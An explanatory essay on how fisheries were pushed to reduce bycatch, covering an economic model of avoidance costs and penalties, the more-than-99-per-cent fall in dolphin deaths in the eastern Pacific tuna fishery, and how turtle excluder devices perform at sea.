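# How powerful actors were made to limit incidental harm to beings they ignore

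## What is incidental harm, and how can we tell what reduced it?

Incidental harm is a by-product of what an actor does, and is neither the actor's aim nor a means to it. Commercial boats fishing for tuna, shrimp or hake also drown large numbers of turtles, dolphins and seabirds, and mowers and combine harvesters kill animals that live in the crop. Governments, campaigners and the industries have tried many ways to reduce these deaths, with very uneven results. Dolphin deaths in the yellowfin tuna fishery fell by more than 99 per cent, according to NOAA Fisheries, the US government's fisheries agency, but remedies that looked similar achieved little elsewhere.

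Albatross deaths from trawling are an example of incidental harm. A trawler tows a cone-shaped net on long cables called warps. When the crew throws fish waste overboard, albatrosses gather to feed on it, and some of them hit the warps or get tangled in the net. The crew can't sell the dead birds, and killing them doesn't help it catch fish. If every albatross vanished, the crew would go on fishing exactly as before, which is a fair test of whether a harm is incidental.

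Suppose also that the crew is an indifferent actor, one whose choices give the harmed beings no weight except where harming them is also bad for the actor. A deckhand who feels sorry about the birds but doesn't bother with the gear that would keep them away is still indifferent in this sense. Real fishers vary. Huang, Rice and colleagues, in *Effects of fishery bycatch-mitigation measures on marine vulnerable fauna and target catch*, note that some may put up with losses to animals that matter in their culture. But indifference is a useful starting assumption, because a remedy that works on people who don't care should usually work on people who do.

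### Bycatch and its scale

In the fishing trade, this harm is called bycatch, the capture of animals that the fisher was not trying to catch and keep. Squires and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mitigating Bycatch* why markets do so little to reduce it. Some bycatch is underpriced, such as young fish that sell for less than the value the stock loses when they are caught. Protected animals such as turtles and albatrosses have no price because nobody may legally sell them, so the price of the fish does not reflect their deaths.

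The line between incidental and intended harm is blurry. University of British Columbia researchers compiled a global inventory of bottom-trawl catches in 2026. According to ScienceBlog, about 95 per cent of the species in it were unintended catch, yet crews kept about 64 per cent of that catch. Crews have less reason to avoid an animal they can sell than one that only fouls the net.

Nobody knows how many endangered, threatened or protected animals marine fisheries catch and throw back each year worldwide. Gray and Kennelly (2018), in *Bycatches of endangered, threatened and protected species in marine fisheries*, estimate at least 20 million, "albeit quite imprecisely". They could not give a margin of error, and many of those animals may survive. Unwanted catch as a whole, including ordinary fish, is usually measured by weight. *Discards and Bycatch*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture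 Organization (FAO), puts discards at 9.1 million tonnes a year between 2010 and 2014, or 10.8 per cent of the catch.

Estimates for particular animals are somewhat firmer. *A global meta-analysis of gillnet bycatch of toothed whales* estimates that gillnets (walls of netting that entangle whatever swims into them) caught about 50,000 dolphins, porpoises and other toothed whales a year from 1990 to 2020. For seabirds, the Seabird Tracking Database's *New study finds at least 44,000 seabirds are killed each year* cites 400,000 deaths a year in gillnets and 160,000 on longlines (lines carrying thousands of baited hooks). The 44,000 in its title covers only deaths in the 27 trawl fisheries that had usable data. The most recent figure comes from FAO's *Study gives fresh impetus to reduce seabird bycatch in Southern Hemisphere fisheries*, published in October 2026, which reports bycatch of at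 least 30,000 birds a year in the southern open-ocean longline fisheries that its partners assessed. That is far below 160,000, but it covers fewer fisheries, so the two figures can't be used to establish a trend.

### Four mechanisms, and the limits they serve

Attempts to reduce incidental harm work mainly through four mechanisms. Technology changes the equipment so that animals escape or stay away. For example, a bird-scaring line trails bright streamers behind a fishing boat. Monitoring puts an observer or a camera on board, so that somebody other than the crew knows what died. Liability attaches a legal penalty to the harm. Norms and market pressure work through custom and reputation, as when supermarkets drop the product or other skippers think less of the offender.

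Economists tend to classify remedies differently, by who applies the pressure. Squires and colleagues sort them into private arrangements, direct regulation, incentives that put a price on bycatch, and liability, which they treat as a hybrid of regulation and incentive. Under either scheme, the categories overlap in practice. A law that requires bird-scaring lines, for example, combines technology with liability, and the liability has little effect without monitoring. Lent, Squires and colleagues (2022), in *Multidisciplinary Approaches to Mitigating Fisheries Bycatch*, write that top-down regulation has produced few success stories. This seems a little harsh, given that seabird deaths in Namibia's hake trawl fishery fell from 7,030 a year to 1,452 between 2009 and 2017. According to the Seabird Tracking Database, the decline was due to a legal requirement to use bird-scaring lines, along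 with training for crews.

A limit sets how much harm is acceptable, and the four mechanisms are ways of keeping to it. New Zealand, for example, caps the number of sea lions that its squid trawlers may kill. The strictest form is a hard cap, which closes the fishery or stops the vessel once the count reaches the limit. Van Wert (2025) describes a hard cap for false killer whales, a large species of dolphin, that closes part of the longline grounds when a set number of the animals have died or been seriously injured within a year. Nobody can tell when the count has reached the cap without monitoring, and vessels that lack suitable gear can stay under it only by fishing less.

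Limits also differ in what they count. An absolute limit restricts the total, such as the number of sea lions per year. A relative limit restricts the bycatch rate, which is the number caught per unit of fishing effort, such as turtles per thousand hooks. A fleet can meet a relative limit every year and still kill more turtles by setting more hooks.

### When avoiding the harm pays

An indifferent operator avoids a harm when avoiding it is cheaper than causing it. Written out, the condition is

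C < (p × F) + S + H

Here C is the cost of avoidance, including equipment, labour and any fish that get away. The chance of being caught and punished is p, and F is the size of the punishment, so their product is the expected penalty. S is the value of sales lost if buyers object. H is the operator's own losses and risks from the harm, which are easy to overlook. Huang and colleagues list lost bait, lost fish, damaged gear and time spent dealing with the animal, and Zollett (2009) adds danger to the crew.

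In an invented example of the rule, a longline skipper can buy a device that keeps seabirds off the hooks for 2,000 a season. The fine for killing protected birds is 20,000, buyers don't care about the birds, and killing them costs the skipper nothing apart from the fine. The expected penalty equals the price of the device when the chance of detection is 10 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is only 1,000, and the skipper does better not to buy the device. If it is 15 per cent, the expected penalty is 3,000, so the skipper buys it.

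Now suppose that the birds were stealing bait, and the device saves 2,500 worth of bait a season. The skipper then gains 500 a season by fitting it, even if the chance of detection is zero.

Each mechanism changes a different part of the sum. Technology lowers C or lets the operator recover H. Monitoring raises p, liability raises F, and market pressure raises S. Norms fit only partly, because a skipper who spares birds out of decency is no longer indifferent. Only the fear of what others will think or do belongs in the sum. *A practical framework to evaluate the feasibility of incentive-based approaches* (Bellanger, Dudouet and colleagues, 2025) examines seven cases and stresses the importance of a credible threat, such as closure of the fishery or loss of a market. In these terms, an empty threat has a large F but a p close to zero.

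In theory, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. With p at 5 per cent, any fine above 40,000 would persuade the skipper to use the device. Whether real operators respond to a rare, ruinous fine as they do to a frequent, modest one is an empirical question. p is also the chance of being punished, not just detected. If cameras record the deaths on 15 per cent of trips but the authorities pursue only a third of the cases, p falls back to 5 per cent and the skipper is again better off without the device.

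Whether the skipper buys the device also depends on the kind of liability. Suppose the device prevents only half of the deaths and so halves the chance of a fine. Under strict liability, where the operator pays for the harm however careful the crew was, a 15 per cent chance of detection means the device saves the skipper 1,500, which is less than it costs. Under a negligence rule, the operator pays only for carelessness, and Squires and colleagues point out that full compliance with the regulations can count as proof of care. If the regulations require the device, fitting it removes the whole expected fine of 3,000, so the skipper buys it. But the skipper then has no incentive to do more than the regulations require, because there is no fine for the remaining deaths.

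A device that pays for itself ought to spread without a law. Huang and colleagues pooled experiments on 42 changes to gear or bait and found that bycatch fell by about 40 per cent on average, with no statistically significant effect on the catch the fishers wanted. Yet few of those experiments worked out how much equipment and labour the measures required or how much risk they posed to the crew. Hilborn, Gilman and colleagues point out in *Comparing effectiveness of experimental and implemented bycatch reduction measures* that most fleets have not widely adopted modified gear. This suggests that for many operators C still exceeds the benefit, or at least that they believe it does.

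### Reading the evidence

Finding out which mechanism reduced a harm is harder than finding out that the harm fell, and even the fall may be an illusion.

Total bycatch is the bycatch rate multiplied by the amount of fishing. A fleet that sets 10 million hooks and catches 0.2 birds per thousand hooks kills 2,000 birds. If it halves the rate but sets twice as many hooks, it still kills 2,000. A total can also fall because boats stayed in port. Pacific Wild's *Salmon Bycatch is Down, but Can we Celebrate?* raises this worry, since a decline that came from less fishing may reverse as soon as the boats go back out.

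Deaths can rise even while a population recovers. The Saimaa ringed seal is a subspecies that lives in a Finnish lake. *Effects of fishing restrictions on the recovery* estimates that its deaths in fishing gear rose 1.7-fold between the 1990s and 2010–2021. Over the same period, the number of seals that survived their first 15 months rose 3.1-fold. Total deaths rose because there were more seals to catch, although deaths per young seal fell from 0.41 to 0.32.

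A device may also work less well in a working fleet than in a trial. Researchers running a trial fit the device, check it and have every reason to use it properly, while a tired crew may not. Cox, Lewison and colleagues (2007) drew attention to this gap in a paper subtitled "The ideal and the real", and Hilborn and colleagues find that relatively few studies have tracked what happened after a whole fleet adopted a change. In the studies that did, gear changes cut bycatch by between 40 per cent and nearly 100 per cent. Those figures usually leave out animals that escape the gear and later die of their injuries.

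Recorded harm also depends on whether anyone was watching. The skipper in the example faces a p close to 1 with an observer on board and close to zero without one, and so has good reason to use the device only on observed trips. Multiplying the rate on those trips by the size of the fleet will therefore tend to underestimate total deaths, unless observers cover nearly all trips. Even a diligent observer will miss many deaths. A bird that hits a warp, for example, can sink before anyone sees it. The figures for only two of the 27 trawl fisheries behind the 44,000 estimate allowed for unrecorded deaths. Among the Saimaa seals, researchers estimated 1.8 unobserved deaths in fishing gear for each observed one.

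Counting the wrong event can mislead just as badly. *Conservation impacts and hidden actions in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), by Booth, Pienkowski and colleagues, describes a scheme that paid fishers on small Indonesian boats to release hammerhead sharks and wedgefish, a kind of ray, alive. Judged by releases alone, the scheme cut wedgefish deaths by 71 per cent and hammerhead deaths by 4 per cent. But *Paying fishers to release endangered catches can aid conservation*, by Booth and Milner-Gulland, reports that some vessels responded by catching more of these animals, which reduced the benefit. This response could be detected only because the trial was randomised and had a comparison group of boats outside the scheme.

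Several remedies are often introduced together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one reduced the harm. Seabird deaths in South Africa's hake trawl fishery fell from 9,300 a year to 990 between 2004 and 2010, a drop of 89 per cent. The Seabird Tracking Database credits both bird-scaring lines and a reduction in fishing, but we can't tell from those two totals how much each contributed. Using several remedies can still be better for the birds. FAO reports that bird-scaring lines, weighted lines and setting hooks at night work better in combination, and several of the international bodies that manage high-seas fisheries require more than one.

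Finally, the harm may have moved elsewhere. When regulators closed Hawaii's longline fishery for swordfish to protect turtles, bycatch in that fishery stopped. But according to Squires and colleagues, unregulated fleets with higher bycatch rates caught the swordfish instead, and Hawaii imported it frozen. Counting turtles only on Hawaiian boats would have made the closure look like a complete success. Harm can also shift between species, even on a single boat. Baiting longlines with mackerel reduces the catch of turtles, but Huang and colleagues warn that it probably increases the catch of sharks and rays.

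## How did dolphin deaths in the tuna fishery fall by more than 99 per cent?

In the eastern tropical Pacific, off the coast from Mexico to Peru, large yellowfin tuna swim underneath schools of dolphins. Water with very little oxygen lies close below the surface there and keeps the tuna shallow. Nobody is sure why the tuna and dolphins travel together, but *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) suggests that it may protect one or both from predators. The tuna stay with the dolphins even when the dolphins leave a feeding ground. This helps fishing crews find the tuna, because a lookout can see the dolphins when they surface to breathe.

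Before the late 1950s, crews caught these tuna one at a time with a pole and line. Strong synthetic netting and a hydraulic hauling block then allowed them to surround a whole school with a purse seine, a net up to 2 kilometres long and 250 metres deep that closes at the bottom like a drawstring bag. In what fishers call a dolphin set, the crew first finds a school of dolphins, now mostly by radar or from a helicopter. Speedboats chase the dolphins towards the ship and hold them together while the ship lays the net around them. The crew then closes the bottom of the net with both dolphins and tuna inside.

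Dolphin sets are lucrative because they catch the largest yellowfin. Canneries pay more for large fish because they yield more meat for less labour, according to *Dolphins and the Tuna Industry* (1992), a review by US scientific advisers at the National Research Council. In 2024, dolphin sets accounted for 69 per cent of the yellowfin catch, according to the *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025) by the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), the international body that manages tuna fishing in the region.

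The dolphin deaths are incidental, even though the crews catch the dolphins on purpose. Crews chase and capture dolphins because this is their best way of finding tuna. If all the dolphins then swim away alive, the crew loses nothing and probably saves itself some work.

### Backdown and the Medina panel

A large yellowfin is about as big as a dolphin, so no mesh size will let out one and hold the other. Crews solved this with a manoeuvre called backdown, which relies on the fact that dolphins in a net gather near the surface while tuna tend to stay deeper. It works as follows:

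1. The crew closes the bottom of the net and hauls about two thirds of it aboard.
2. The ship goes into reverse, which pulls the rest of the net into a long, narrow channel. The dolphins collect at the far end.
3. As the ship keeps reversing, the floating edge of the net at that end, called the corkline, sinks 1 to 3 metres below the surface.
4. The dolphins spill out over the corkline. Crew members in the water or on a raft push the stragglers over by hand.

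A captain from San Diego probably made the first backdown in 1959. After further development in 1961, the technique spread quickly through the San Diego fleet, which made most of the dolphin sets at the time.

Backdown did not save dolphins that caught a beak or a flipper in the mesh and drowned before they reached the corkline. In what fishers called disaster sets, whole schools panicked and hundreds of dolphins died at once. After a meeting of captains in 1970, Harold Medina replaced the usual 4¼-inch mesh with a panel of 2-inch mesh in the part of his net where dolphins escape. The panel was 720 feet long and 33 feet deep. His cousin Joseph altered his own net in a similar way, and both men reported fewer deaths in the 1971 season. Owners had voluntarily fitted Medina panels to 40 to 50 per cent of US tuna seiners by the end of 1972, and to 60 to 70 per cent by 1973.

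Captains had a selfish reason to do all this, because getting dolphins out of a net took a long time, as Ballance and colleagues point out. In the previous section's sum, H (the operator's own losses from the harm) was large and C (the cost of avoidance) was small. Backdown needs no new equipment and takes about a quarter of an hour. The Medina panel is a slightly less clear case of self-interest, because the American public had known about the dolphin deaths since the mid-1960s and some captains may have hoped to head off a law.

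By 1975, crews were using backdown to release about 95 per cent of the dolphins they caught, and other means to release another 3 per cent. A captain who had freed 98 dolphins out of 100 saved very little time by freeing the last two, so self-interest gave him little reason to do it. But the fleet caught so many dolphins that even 2 per cent was a large number. Estimates of deaths in 1975 range from 110,000 to 194,000. If those were the remaining 2 per cent, the fleet caught dolphins between 5.5 and 9.7 million times that year, counting an animal again each time it went into a net.

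### Deaths, laws and flags

Accounts of the decline usually start from a very weak estimate of 550,000 dolphin deaths in 1961. Of the several thousand fishing trips between 1959 and 1970, only three produced even marginally usable data on dolphin deaths. Former crew members worried about the killing supplied the figures for two of those trips, and a government observer supplied them for the third. The National Research Council concluded that the estimates for the years before 1973 have "little or no statistical value", except to show that a great many dolphins died.

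Deaths in 2024 were also more than 99 per cent below the 1986 level, so the 99 per cent figure doesn't depend on the 1961 estimate. By 1986, observers were sampling the international fleet and the estimates were much better. In the table, the figures for 1975 and 1977 come from the National Research Council and those from 1979 onwards from IATTC.

| Year | Estimated dolphin deaths | What had happened by then |
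|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 550,000 (very uncertain) | Backdown was spreading through the San Diego fleet |
| 1975 | 110,000–194,000 | US law required reductions, and most US seiners had Medina panels |
| 1977 | 22,000–51,000 | US regulations had adopted the industry's gear |
| 1979 | 21,331 | IATTC had begun to put observers on the international fleet |
| 1986 | 132,169 | Many US vessels had changed flag or left |
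| 1989 | 98,451 | Every US vessel carried an observer |
| 1992 | 15,539 | Fishing nations had signed the La Jolla Agreement |
| 1993 | 3,601 | Each vessel had its own limit on dolphin deaths |
| 2000 | 1,636 | The limits had become part of a binding treaty |
| 2024 | 859 | |
| 2025 | 942 | |

The US Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972. The Act set a goal of reducing dolphin deaths to "insignificant levels approaching zero", but gave the industry and government scientists two years to find better methods before regulation began. The death toll hardly moved at first and was still above 100,000 in 1976, but it fell by more than half in 1977. A smaller fleet can't explain the drop, because the fleet's total carrying capacity was about the same in both years.

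The National Research Council attributes this drop largely to gear that the industry developed and US regulations then adopted. But it is hard to credit technology or law alone, because the industry did much of the work under a statute that required it to solve the problem, and government scientists helped train skippers in backdown and improve the Medina panel. Captains seem to have invented the methods for their own convenience, and the law seems to have made them use those methods more thoroughly.

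By 1980 deaths had fallen to between 20,000 and 30,000, depending on the source. Congress amended the Act in 1981, and according to Ballance and colleagues, the strict new rules contributed to many US owners deciding to register their vessels in other countries or fish elsewhere. A vessel under a foreign flag could keep setting nets around dolphins in the same waters without obeying US rules.

The National Research Council's figures show how much this weakened the law. Between 1979 and 1986, the US share of the fleet's capacity fell from 61 per cent to 35 per cent. Deaths on US vessels hardly changed, going from about 18,000 to about 21,000, while deaths on all other vessels rose from about 3,500 to about 112,000.

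Reflagging explains only part of the increase. The capacity of the non-US fleet grew by 10 per cent between those two years, while the number of dolphins it killed rose more than thirtyfold. The number of foreign vessels that set on dolphins may have grown faster than the foreign fleet as a whole, but the way they fished must also have changed. The National Research Council points to the price of tuna. Between 1985 and 1987 canneries paid much more for large yellowfin than for small, so crews concentrated on dolphin sets. Large yellowfin were also unusually plentiful, and the average catch per dolphin set was roughly double what it had been in the early 1980s. Bigger catches take longer to handle, and more dolphins die the longer they stay in a net. US crews faced the same pressures, and their vessels killed about three times as many dolphins per tonne of carrying capacity in 1986 as in 1979.

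Congress tightened the law again in 1988. The amendments put an observer on every US vessel, banned sets that continued after sundown and set performance standards for individual captains. Deaths on US vessels fell from about 20,000 in 1988 to 5,083 in 1990. But only 13 per cent of the dolphins killed in the fishery in 1989 died in American nets. US law could reduce the other deaths only indirectly, by restricting tuna imports from countries with worse records.

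### A limit for each vessel

In 1992 the countries whose vessels set on dolphins signed the La Jolla Agreement. It created the Dolphin Mortality Limit, a hard cap on the number of dolphins each vessel may kill in a year. A vessel that reaches its limit must stop setting on dolphins, though it may still catch tuna in other ways. A later section explains why an individual limit may work better than a shared one.

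In 2024 the limit for the whole fleet was 5,000 dolphin deaths. IATTC's director held back 100 for special cases, which left 4,900 to divide among the 119 qualified vessels that had asked for a share, or about 41 each. Owners may not sell their limits. A vessel that has made no dolphin sets by 1 April normally loses its limit, unless it can show that something beyond its control kept it from fishing.

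Independent observers count the dolphin deaths. In 2024 observers sailed on all 1,052 trips by purse seiners that can carry more than 363 tonnes of fish. About 60 per cent of the observers worked for IATTC and most of the others for national programmes. Each week the vessel sends the observer's tally to IATTC, which keeps a running total. A review panel of governments, industry representatives and environmental groups examines possible violations. IATTC can't punish violators. The country whose flag the vessel flies decides whether to do so.

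This last link looks weak. At its two meetings in 2024, the panel identified six possible breaches of the rules on equipment and captains, and two cases of interference with an observer. By September 2025, none of the eight had led to a penalty. Ecuador dismissed three of the possible breaches because the paperwork contained erasures or amendments and so could not serve as evidence. It found that the other three were not infractions because the vessels had made no dolphin sets on those trips. The two interference cases were still under investigation. In October 2025, the United States proposed that observers testify at hearings when necessary. Supporters said that governments were likely to lose cases without their testimony. Opponents replied that observers were there to do science and earned too little to take on the legal risk. The proposal failed for lack of consensus, according to IATTC's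 *Meeting Report* (2025).

But there seem to be few serious violations to punish. No vessel exceeded its limit in 2024. IATTC's *Cases of Possible Non-Compliance with the Operational Requirements for Vessels* (2026) lists only four possible violations in data from 762 more recent trips. In one, a captain who had caught no tuna skipped backdown and told the observer that he would free the dolphins by opening the net another way. Two vessels fished without a Medina panel, but they were fishing for tuna that were not swimming with dolphins.

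The fleet killed 859 dolphins in 2024, less than a fifth of what the limits allowed. IATTC's *Review of Dolphin Mortality Limits (DMLs) for 2025 and 2026* (2026) reports 942 deaths in 2025 and 585 in 2026 up to 29 July. In 2025, the limit was 45 dolphins per vessel, but the average vessel killed between nine and ten, and 27 vessels killed none. Since 2023, the fleet has killed about one dolphin for every 12 sets (0.08 per set).

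A limit can influence captains even if most vessels come nowhere near it, because deaths are not spread evenly over the year. In 1989 a few captains averaged more than 20 dolphin deaths per set, a rate that would use up a limit of 41 in about two sets. A captain who wants to go on making dolphin sets until December has good reason to keep a wide margin in case one set goes badly.

### How much did each step explain?

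Crews must have become much better at getting dolphins out of the nets alive, because less fishing cannot explain the decline in deaths since the late 1980s. The fleet still makes more than 10,000 dolphin sets a year. At the 2024 rate of deaths per set, it would have to make about 1.2 million sets to kill as many dolphins as it did in 1989.

The new limits can't explain most of the decline either, because they only took effect in 1993. Annual deaths fell by about 83,000 between 1989 and 1992, which is 85 per cent of the decline between 1989 and 2024. During those years, IATTC was training captains and sending observers on more trips. The biggest US canners announced in April 1990 that they would stop buying tuna caught with dolphins, and deaths that year were 45 per cent lower than in 1989. The National Research Council, writing before the limits came in, considered education, the ban on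 sundown sets and the performance standards for skippers especially important. In 1992 some captains may also have been practising for limits they knew were coming. No comparable group of vessels was free from all of these pressures, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

The limits look much better in proportional terms. Deaths fell by 77 per cent between 1992 and 1993, a steeper drop than in any of the preceding years. But observers reached nearly all large vessels at about the same time as the limits arrived, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. The method of counting also changed. Up to 1992 researchers estimated deaths from a sample of sets, and from 1993 they added up the deaths that observers had recorded. Part of the drop could therefore be an artefact of the new method, although other records suggest that most of it was real. The share of sets that killed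 no dolphins rose from 73 to 84 per cent in the same year, and the share in which the net collapsed fell from 22 to 13 per cent.

Changes in gear and fishing practice gave dolphins a way out of the net, and Ballance and colleagues attribute the most significant successes to them. But captains had backdown by 1961 and the Medina panel by 1971, and the fleet still killed more than 130,000 dolphins in 1986. After that, deaths fell mostly because crews got better at using the methods they already had.

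The number of deaths depended heavily on the skill of captains and crews. In 1989 about 15 per cent of captains accounted for half of the deaths, although some of them simply made more sets. A badly aligned Medina panel more than doubled deaths per set. Deaths averaged 5.1 per set when a crewman worked from a raft in the backdown channel and 11.6 when nobody did. In one large sample, the 9 per cent of sets that finished in the dark caused 26 per cent of the deaths. These problems could be fixed without any new invention, but the worst captains needed a reason to fix them. Observers, performance standards, buyers and vessel limits all gave them one, within about five years of one another.

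The dolphins may also have contributed to the decline by learning from earlier captures. Deaths per set were lower in areas where crews had made more sets in the past, and researchers in the 1970s saw netted dolphins move to the escape end of the channel before backdown began.

### What the count leaves out

The official figure includes only deaths that an observer saw and recorded. Ballance told Hakai Magazine's *In Graphic Detail* that there are signs some observers report too few. At the October 2025 meeting, IATTC's members discussed an "extraordinary case of high mortality" on a 2024 trip that the observer had not properly reported, and referred it to the government concerned. A limit on each vessel also makes honest counting harder, because every dolphin recorded brings the captain closer to losing the right to make dolphin sets. Even so, only enormous under-reporting would overturn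 the main result. If the true toll in 2024 was ten times the recorded one, deaths would still have fallen by 93 per cent since 1986.

Harm that leaves no body in the net is a more serious problem. A young calf keeps up by swimming close beside its mother and riding in the flow of water around her. *Dolphin cow-calf separation during purse seine fishing operations in the EPO* describes how this may stop working at very high speed, so that the calf falls behind during the chase. Observers would record nothing, because the calf never enters the net.

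Records from 1973 to 1990 fit this account. Of the lactating spotted dolphins killed in 9,397 sets, 75 to 95 per cent had no calf with them. If all the missing calves died, they would add 14 per cent to the number of calves reported killed. But the researchers could examine only dead females, and they had to assume that a calf doesn't survive without its mother. It is also unclear how to apply the 14 per cent today. If calves get lost because of the chase, the number lost should depend on the number of chases, and crews still make thousands every year.

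Scientists estimated that from 1998 to 2000, crews chased northeastern offshore spotted dolphins, the population they target most, 6.8 million times a year and netted them 2 million times. That is about 11 chases and three captures per dolphin each year. Eastern spinner dolphins were chased between five and six times a year on average and netted less than once.

Several studies have found that dolphins reproduce less where or when there is more fishing. Skin and blubber samples from 212 female spotted dolphins showed that pregnancy was less common in schools with more fishing nearby. A study of aerial photographs found fewer calves among spotted dolphins in years with more sets, but no such pattern among spinners. This could be because crews chase spinners less often, or because something other than fishing caused the pattern in spotted dolphins. None of these correlations establishes a cause.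 In 1992, the National Research Council saw no evidence of major social disruption and noted that experienced dolphins seemed calmer in the net.

The unseen harm is plausible because the dolphins did not recover as expected. By 1993 scientists had estimated that the northeastern offshore spotted dolphin was down to 19 per cent of its pre-fishery numbers, and the eastern spinner to 44 per cent. In 1992 the National Research Council thought dolphin populations would probably increase substantially if deaths fell to 20,000 a year. Deaths soon fell far below that, and government scientists expected the two depleted populations to grow by about 4 per cent a year. But surveys from 1998 to 2000 put growth at 1.7 per cent for the spotted dolphins and 1.4 per cent for the spinners, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

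Hidden harm would have to be far greater than the recorded deaths to explain the gap. There were about 641,000 northeastern offshore spotted dolphins, so a shortfall of 2.3 percentage points is nearly 15,000 animals a year, while observers were recording about 300 deaths a year in that population. With 6.8 million chases a year, that shortfall would require about one extra death or lost birth for every 460 chases.

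In a letter to the US Secretary of Commerce, IATTC argued that the government's scientists had expected too much growth, and that slow growth was unsurprising given that observers recorded so few deaths and the populations numbered in the hundreds of thousands. This could be right if the dolphins were already closer to the number the ocean can support, because populations grow slowly near that limit. Estimates of past dolphin numbers also depend partly on very unreliable death figures from the 1960s. Researchers who modelled the slow recovery found equal support for the fishery and for ecosystem changes as the cause.

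The surveys of 2003 and 2006 produced higher estimates, and a population model based on them suggested that both populations were growing, though the uncertainty was large. More surveys would help to settle the argument, but there have been none since. IATTC still uses abundance figures based on surveys up to 2006 when it reports that the fishery kills less than 0.1 per cent of each population a year.

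The sightings that observers record on tuna vessels are not a reliable measure of dolphin numbers. Scott, Lennert-Cody and colleagues (2016) explain in *Data Available for Assessing Dolphin Population Status in the Eastern Tropical Pacific* that crews search where they expect to find tuna, and that helicopter pilots may not mention dolphins that aren't worth setting nets around. An index based on those sightings may mainly track how good crews are at finding tuna and dolphins together.

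The obstacle to a new survey is its cost, which Scott and colleagues put at about $10 million and which was later estimated at $11 million to $15 million. Observers on every large vessel cost about $1.6 million a year, and members have struggled to agree even on who should pay for them. IATTC's *Note from the Chairperson* (2026) describes two years of disagreement, which members settled only provisionally for 2026. In October 2025 members did approve $810,800 for work on a cheaper method, which estimates the size of a population from how often close relatives turn up in genetic samples.

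Researchers have also begun to investigate the missing calves directly. Between 2023 and 2025 they flew drones from working tuna vessels and filmed 37 chases and 70 encirclements to see whether mothers and calves become separated. Tuna industry groups paid for the work, and the crews knew about the drones, so they may have treated the dolphins more gently than usual. IATTC planned to present an estimate of the effect on population growth in 2026. If the chase kills calves, improving the net won't save them, and crews would have to chase dolphins less often or less hard.

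## Do protective devices work as well at sea as in trials?

Backdown only works if the crew does it well on every set. A device sewn into the net seems more dependable, because it should let animals out even if the crew ignores them. US shrimp trawlers carry such a device for sea turtles. Alaskan longliners protect seabirds with streamer lines, which the crew has to put out for every set. In trials, both devices reduced bycatch by about 90% or more. The turtle device has had a much more troubled history, although streamer lines would seem more likely to fall short in everyday use.

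### A grid that lets turtles out

A shrimp trawler tows its nets along the seabed for two or three hours at a time. A turtle that swims into a net often can't surface to breathe, and drowns. A turtle excluder device is a sloping grid, usually of metal bars, across the narrow part of the net. Shrimp pass between the bars into the bag at the end. A turtle is too big to follow, so the grid steers it to a hole in the top or bottom of the net, where it pushes past a flap and swims away.

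The US fisheries agency began work on the problem in 1976. Its engineers first tried to keep turtles out of the net with a panel of webbing at the mouth, according to Jenkins's *Reducing Sea Turtle Bycatch in Trawl Nets*. Their first design reduced the turtle catch by only 30 per cent and lost 38 to 53 per cent of the shrimp. The second reduced the turtle catch by 79 per cent, but it still lost 15 to 30 per cent of the shrimp and clogged easily.

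A better idea came from shrimpers. For decades, crews in Georgia and South Carolina had used a grid called a jellyball shooter to get rid of cannonball jellyfish, and in 1980 the University of Georgia sent the agency photographs of one. John Watson, who ran the agency's project, and Eddie Toomer, a boat captain under contract to it, each thought of mounting such a grid in a frame. The resulting device released 89 per cent of turtles. Divers noticed that turtles tried to go upwards and had trouble leaving through the bottom of the net. Moving the escape hole to the top raised the release rate to 97 per cent, which became the standard for approving new designs.

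The agency's usual test since 1990 has been rather artificial. Divers release 25 young, captive-reared turtles into a trawl, one at a time, and film them. A turtle still inside after five minutes counts as caught. The sample is small enough for chance to matter. One design passed in 1997 by letting 22 of the 25 escape, and a device that catches one turtle in ten on average would do at least that well about three times out of four.

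A test with small turtles also can't show whether a large one fits through the escape opening. Jenkins cites a 2002 study by Epperly and Teas, which found that as many as 47 per cent of the loggerhead turtles washed up dead had bodies too deep for the smallest legal opening. The agency required much larger openings from 2003. Until then, a shrimper could install an approved device correctly and still drown the biggest turtles, which are among the most important for the population's recovery.

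### Excluders in the working fleet

A correctly built and fitted excluder still catches about 3 per cent of the turtles that enter the net, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Monthly Southeastern Shrimp Otter Trawl Fleet TED Inspections* (2017). A badly fitted one can catch all of them. In 1996 the agency obtained five excluders made of netting from three net shops and found slack webbing in four, apparently because they had been installed incorrectly. When divers released small turtles into the net, all those released near the centre escaped, but 70 per cent of those released near the sides were caught.

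Since 2014, a formal assessment under the Endangered Species Act has required the agency to keep the fleet's average capture rate at or below 12 per cent. This leaves little room for serious faults. If nets with faulty excluders caught every turtle that entered them and the rest caught 3 per cent, the fleet would reach the limit once just over 9 per cent of nets were faulty, though most faults still let some turtles escape.

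To check the fleet against the ceiling, the agency estimates a turtle capture rate from the type and severity of the faults inspectors find in the gear. Nobody counts the turtles actually caught for this check. By this measure, the fleet improved a good deal between 2014 and 2016.

| Period | Gear inspected | Share in violation | Months with an estimated capture rate above 12 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
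| April–December 2014 | 380 vessels | 27 per cent | 4 of 9 |
| 2015 | 306 vessels | 18 per cent | 1 of 12 |
| 2016 | 894 nets | 10 per cent | 0 of 12 |

Part of the last drop in the violation rate may be due only to a change in how inspectors counted violations. In 2016 they began counting nets instead of vessels. Before that, a vessel towing four nets could fail because of one bad net. But the rate had already fallen by a third in 2015.

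The violation rate is also a poor guide to how many turtles the nets catch. In April 2014, 30 per cent of inspected vessels were in violation and the estimated capture rate was 16 per cent. In October 2016, 31 per cent of inspected nets were in violation, but the estimated capture rate was only 4 per cent. If compliant gear caught 3 per cent in both months, faulty gear caught about 47 per cent in April 2014 and 6 per cent in October 2016.

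The latest compliance figure is hard to interpret. In June 2026, NOAA Fisheries' *Reducing Bycatch in Shrimp Trawls Through Education* put compliance in the Gulf of Mexico above 90 per cent, without giving the number of inspections or the severity of the faults. The agency attributes this level to its work with fishing communities, including training and courtesy inspections. During one training patrol, its staff repaired minor faults so that crews could carry on fishing. Compliance has slipped before, and the Southern Shrimp Alliance, an industry group, once ran a campaign to bring it back up to an earlier level of 97 per cent.

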